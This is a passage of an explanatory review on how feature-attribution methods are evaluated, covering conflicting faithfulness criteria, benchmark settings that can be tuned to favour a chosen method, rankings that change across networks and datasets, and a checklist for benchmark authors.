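Here, infidelity is computed by removing one feature at a time. Sufficiency is the drop when only the two highest-ranked features remain, and comprehensiveness is the drop when those two are removed.

| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
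|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different pair of features is best under each criterion, and none of these pairs contains a mistake. Removing x₁ alone lowers the score the most, but keeping only x₁ and x₂ preserves very little of it. Listing two features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and here no pair is best for both.

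Shanklin and colleagues distinguish this from two other kinds of disagreement. People might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, or they might agree on exactly what to measure but make different errors in measuring it. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in a common form with three parts: the changed inputs to compare with the original, the rule for judging the model's response, and the way to combine the judgements. The criteria differ in these parts, and the meaning of "faithfulness" doesn't determine which to choose, so users have to justify their choice by what the explanation is for.

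Their main example is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit, stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley method splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

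This argument doesn't justify every score that fails a degradation test. The framework requires a criterion to use the model's output, which rules out sparseness and complexity, and it also leaves out methods that retrain the model, such as ROAR. Anyone who defends a criterion that scores shuffled explanations higher has to say which claim the shuffled version gets right. For some choices, including what replaces a removed feature, Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether a disagreement concerns the claim or is only a measurement error.

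### Settings that favour a method

A user of a removal score must choose how many pixels to remove at each step, what to replace them with and whether to normalise the attributions. Since the correct explanation is unknown, nobody can show that one reasonable combination is right. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) tested whether someone could exploit this freedom to make a chosen method win.

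They compared LRP, the plain gradient and KernelSHAP on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, chest X-rays and ImageNet photographs. They allowed three step sizes, three replacements (Gaussian noise, uniform noise and blurring), and attributions with or without normalisation. All of these are common in published work, and they give 18 combinations. On the digits, changing only the replacement was enough to change the winner (low is good):

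| Replacement | LRP | Plain gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 25.19 | 20.23 | 23.94 |
| Blurring | 19.31 | 22.96 | 24.87 |

They then searched the combinations for the one that most favoured a chosen method over the other two. On the chest X-rays, the search could make any of the three methods rank first. On the digits, it could do this only for LRP and the plain gradient. On clothing and ImageNet, the plain gradient stayed first whichever method the search favoured.

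A separate search for the best score of a single method improved the plain gradient's score on the X-rays from 23.28 to 4.23. This change probably overstates the effect, because the scores appear to be sums over the removal steps. Removing twice as many pixels at each step would then roughly halve the score, even if the model's confidence fell at the same rate.

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every allowed combination and averaging the ranks. In their Mean Resilience Rank, the best of M methods gets a rank of 0 and the worst gets M − 1, and each rank is divided by M before averaging. With three methods, the score can range from 0 (best) to 0.67 (worst). Across all four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the plain gradient 0.41.

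These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. On digits, clothing and ImageNet, the plain gradient came first in 11 of the 12 comparisons made with the standard settings or found by the search, yet it has the worst average rank on every dataset. The remaining combinations could explain this. But the paper also reports a standard deviation of 0.00 for LRP's rank on clothing, as if the rank never changed. LRP came second in one of those comparisons and last in others. The averages should be checked before anyone uses them to choose a method.

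The remedy is still sound in principle, since a researcher who reports every combination can't hide the unfavourable ones. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy takes a lot of computation, that the ranks depend on which methods are compared, and that someone still has to choose which settings to allow. Averaging also can't remove a fault that all the settings share, so each combination should pass a degradation test before it counts towards the average.

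### Rankings that change with the model and dataset

Even with fixed settings, a benchmark can rank methods differently on another network. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues) compared eight attribution methods in 26 test cases, each combining one of four image datasets, one of six convolutional networks, and either MoRF or LeRF removal. The table counts how often two rankings of the eight methods had a correlation above 0.8.

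| What changed between the two rankings | Correlation above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| MoRF or LeRF removal | 0 of 9 |

Two unrelated rankings of eight methods would have a correlation above 0.8 only about 1% of the time, so the rankings have something in common. But they differ too much for a result on one network to settle which method is best on another. Under MoRF with the network VGG-19, for example, guided backpropagation did very well on ImageNet but came third from last on photographs of food. ROAD, the repair for ROAR's information leak, didn't solve the problem, as no pair of rankings had a correlation above 0.8 in the four cases where Duan and colleagues tried it.

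The rankings were much more stable within a single training run. For a network trained on satellite images, the rankings after 100 and 150 rounds were almost the same as after 200. Repeating an evaluation on several saved versions of one network is therefore a poor substitute for using different networks.

An attribution method may work better on some networks than on others, so a change in ranking doesn't prove that the benchmark is at fault. A degradation series for each network would help separate the two possibilities. A change in ranking is more likely to be real if the score falls steadily on both networks, but if the score stays flat on one of them, the ranking on that network is little evidence of which method is better.

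Duan and colleagues combine the 26 rankings into one leaderboard, called Meta-Rank. For each pair of methods p and q, they take the share P of cases in which p ranks above q and set the difference between their final scores, κ, to

κₚ − κ_q = ln(P / (1 − P))

Solving these equations together gives the gradient multiplied by the input the highest score, 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07. Deconvolution, an older method related to guided backpropagation, has the lowest, −3.97. The gap between the top two corresponds to the first beating the second in about 56% of cases, or 15 of 26. A fair coin would come up heads at least 15 times in 26 tosses more than a quarter of the time, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

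Duan and colleagues hope that a wide range of cases will also cancel out the bias from masking pixels. That would work only if masking favoured different methods in different cases. All 26 cases mask pixels, so any method that masking consistently favours will keep its advantage on the leaderboard.

### What benchmark authors should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It covers the model's output, the baseline, the random seeds and the results of a sanity check, among other things, and it asks for at least one faithfulness measure and one stability measure. It doesn't ask for evidence that those measures respond to damaged explanations. Authors of a benchmark can supply that evidence by reporting the following:

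- Reference: how they made the starting explanation, why it should be better than noise on this model, and which other references they tried.
- Damage: every type they used, the distribution of any noise, and the correlation with the reference at each level.
- Controls: the scores of random, blank and edge-map explanations, and how the software breaks ties.
- Response curve: the average score at every level of damage, given separately for each type of damage, model and dataset.
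- Uncertainty: the numbers of inputs, seeds, trained networks and datasets, with intervals that treat the dataset as the unit when the claim is about datasets in general.
- Settings: all the combinations they tried and the result for each, including the step size, the replacement values, the normalisation and the way they combined removal levels.
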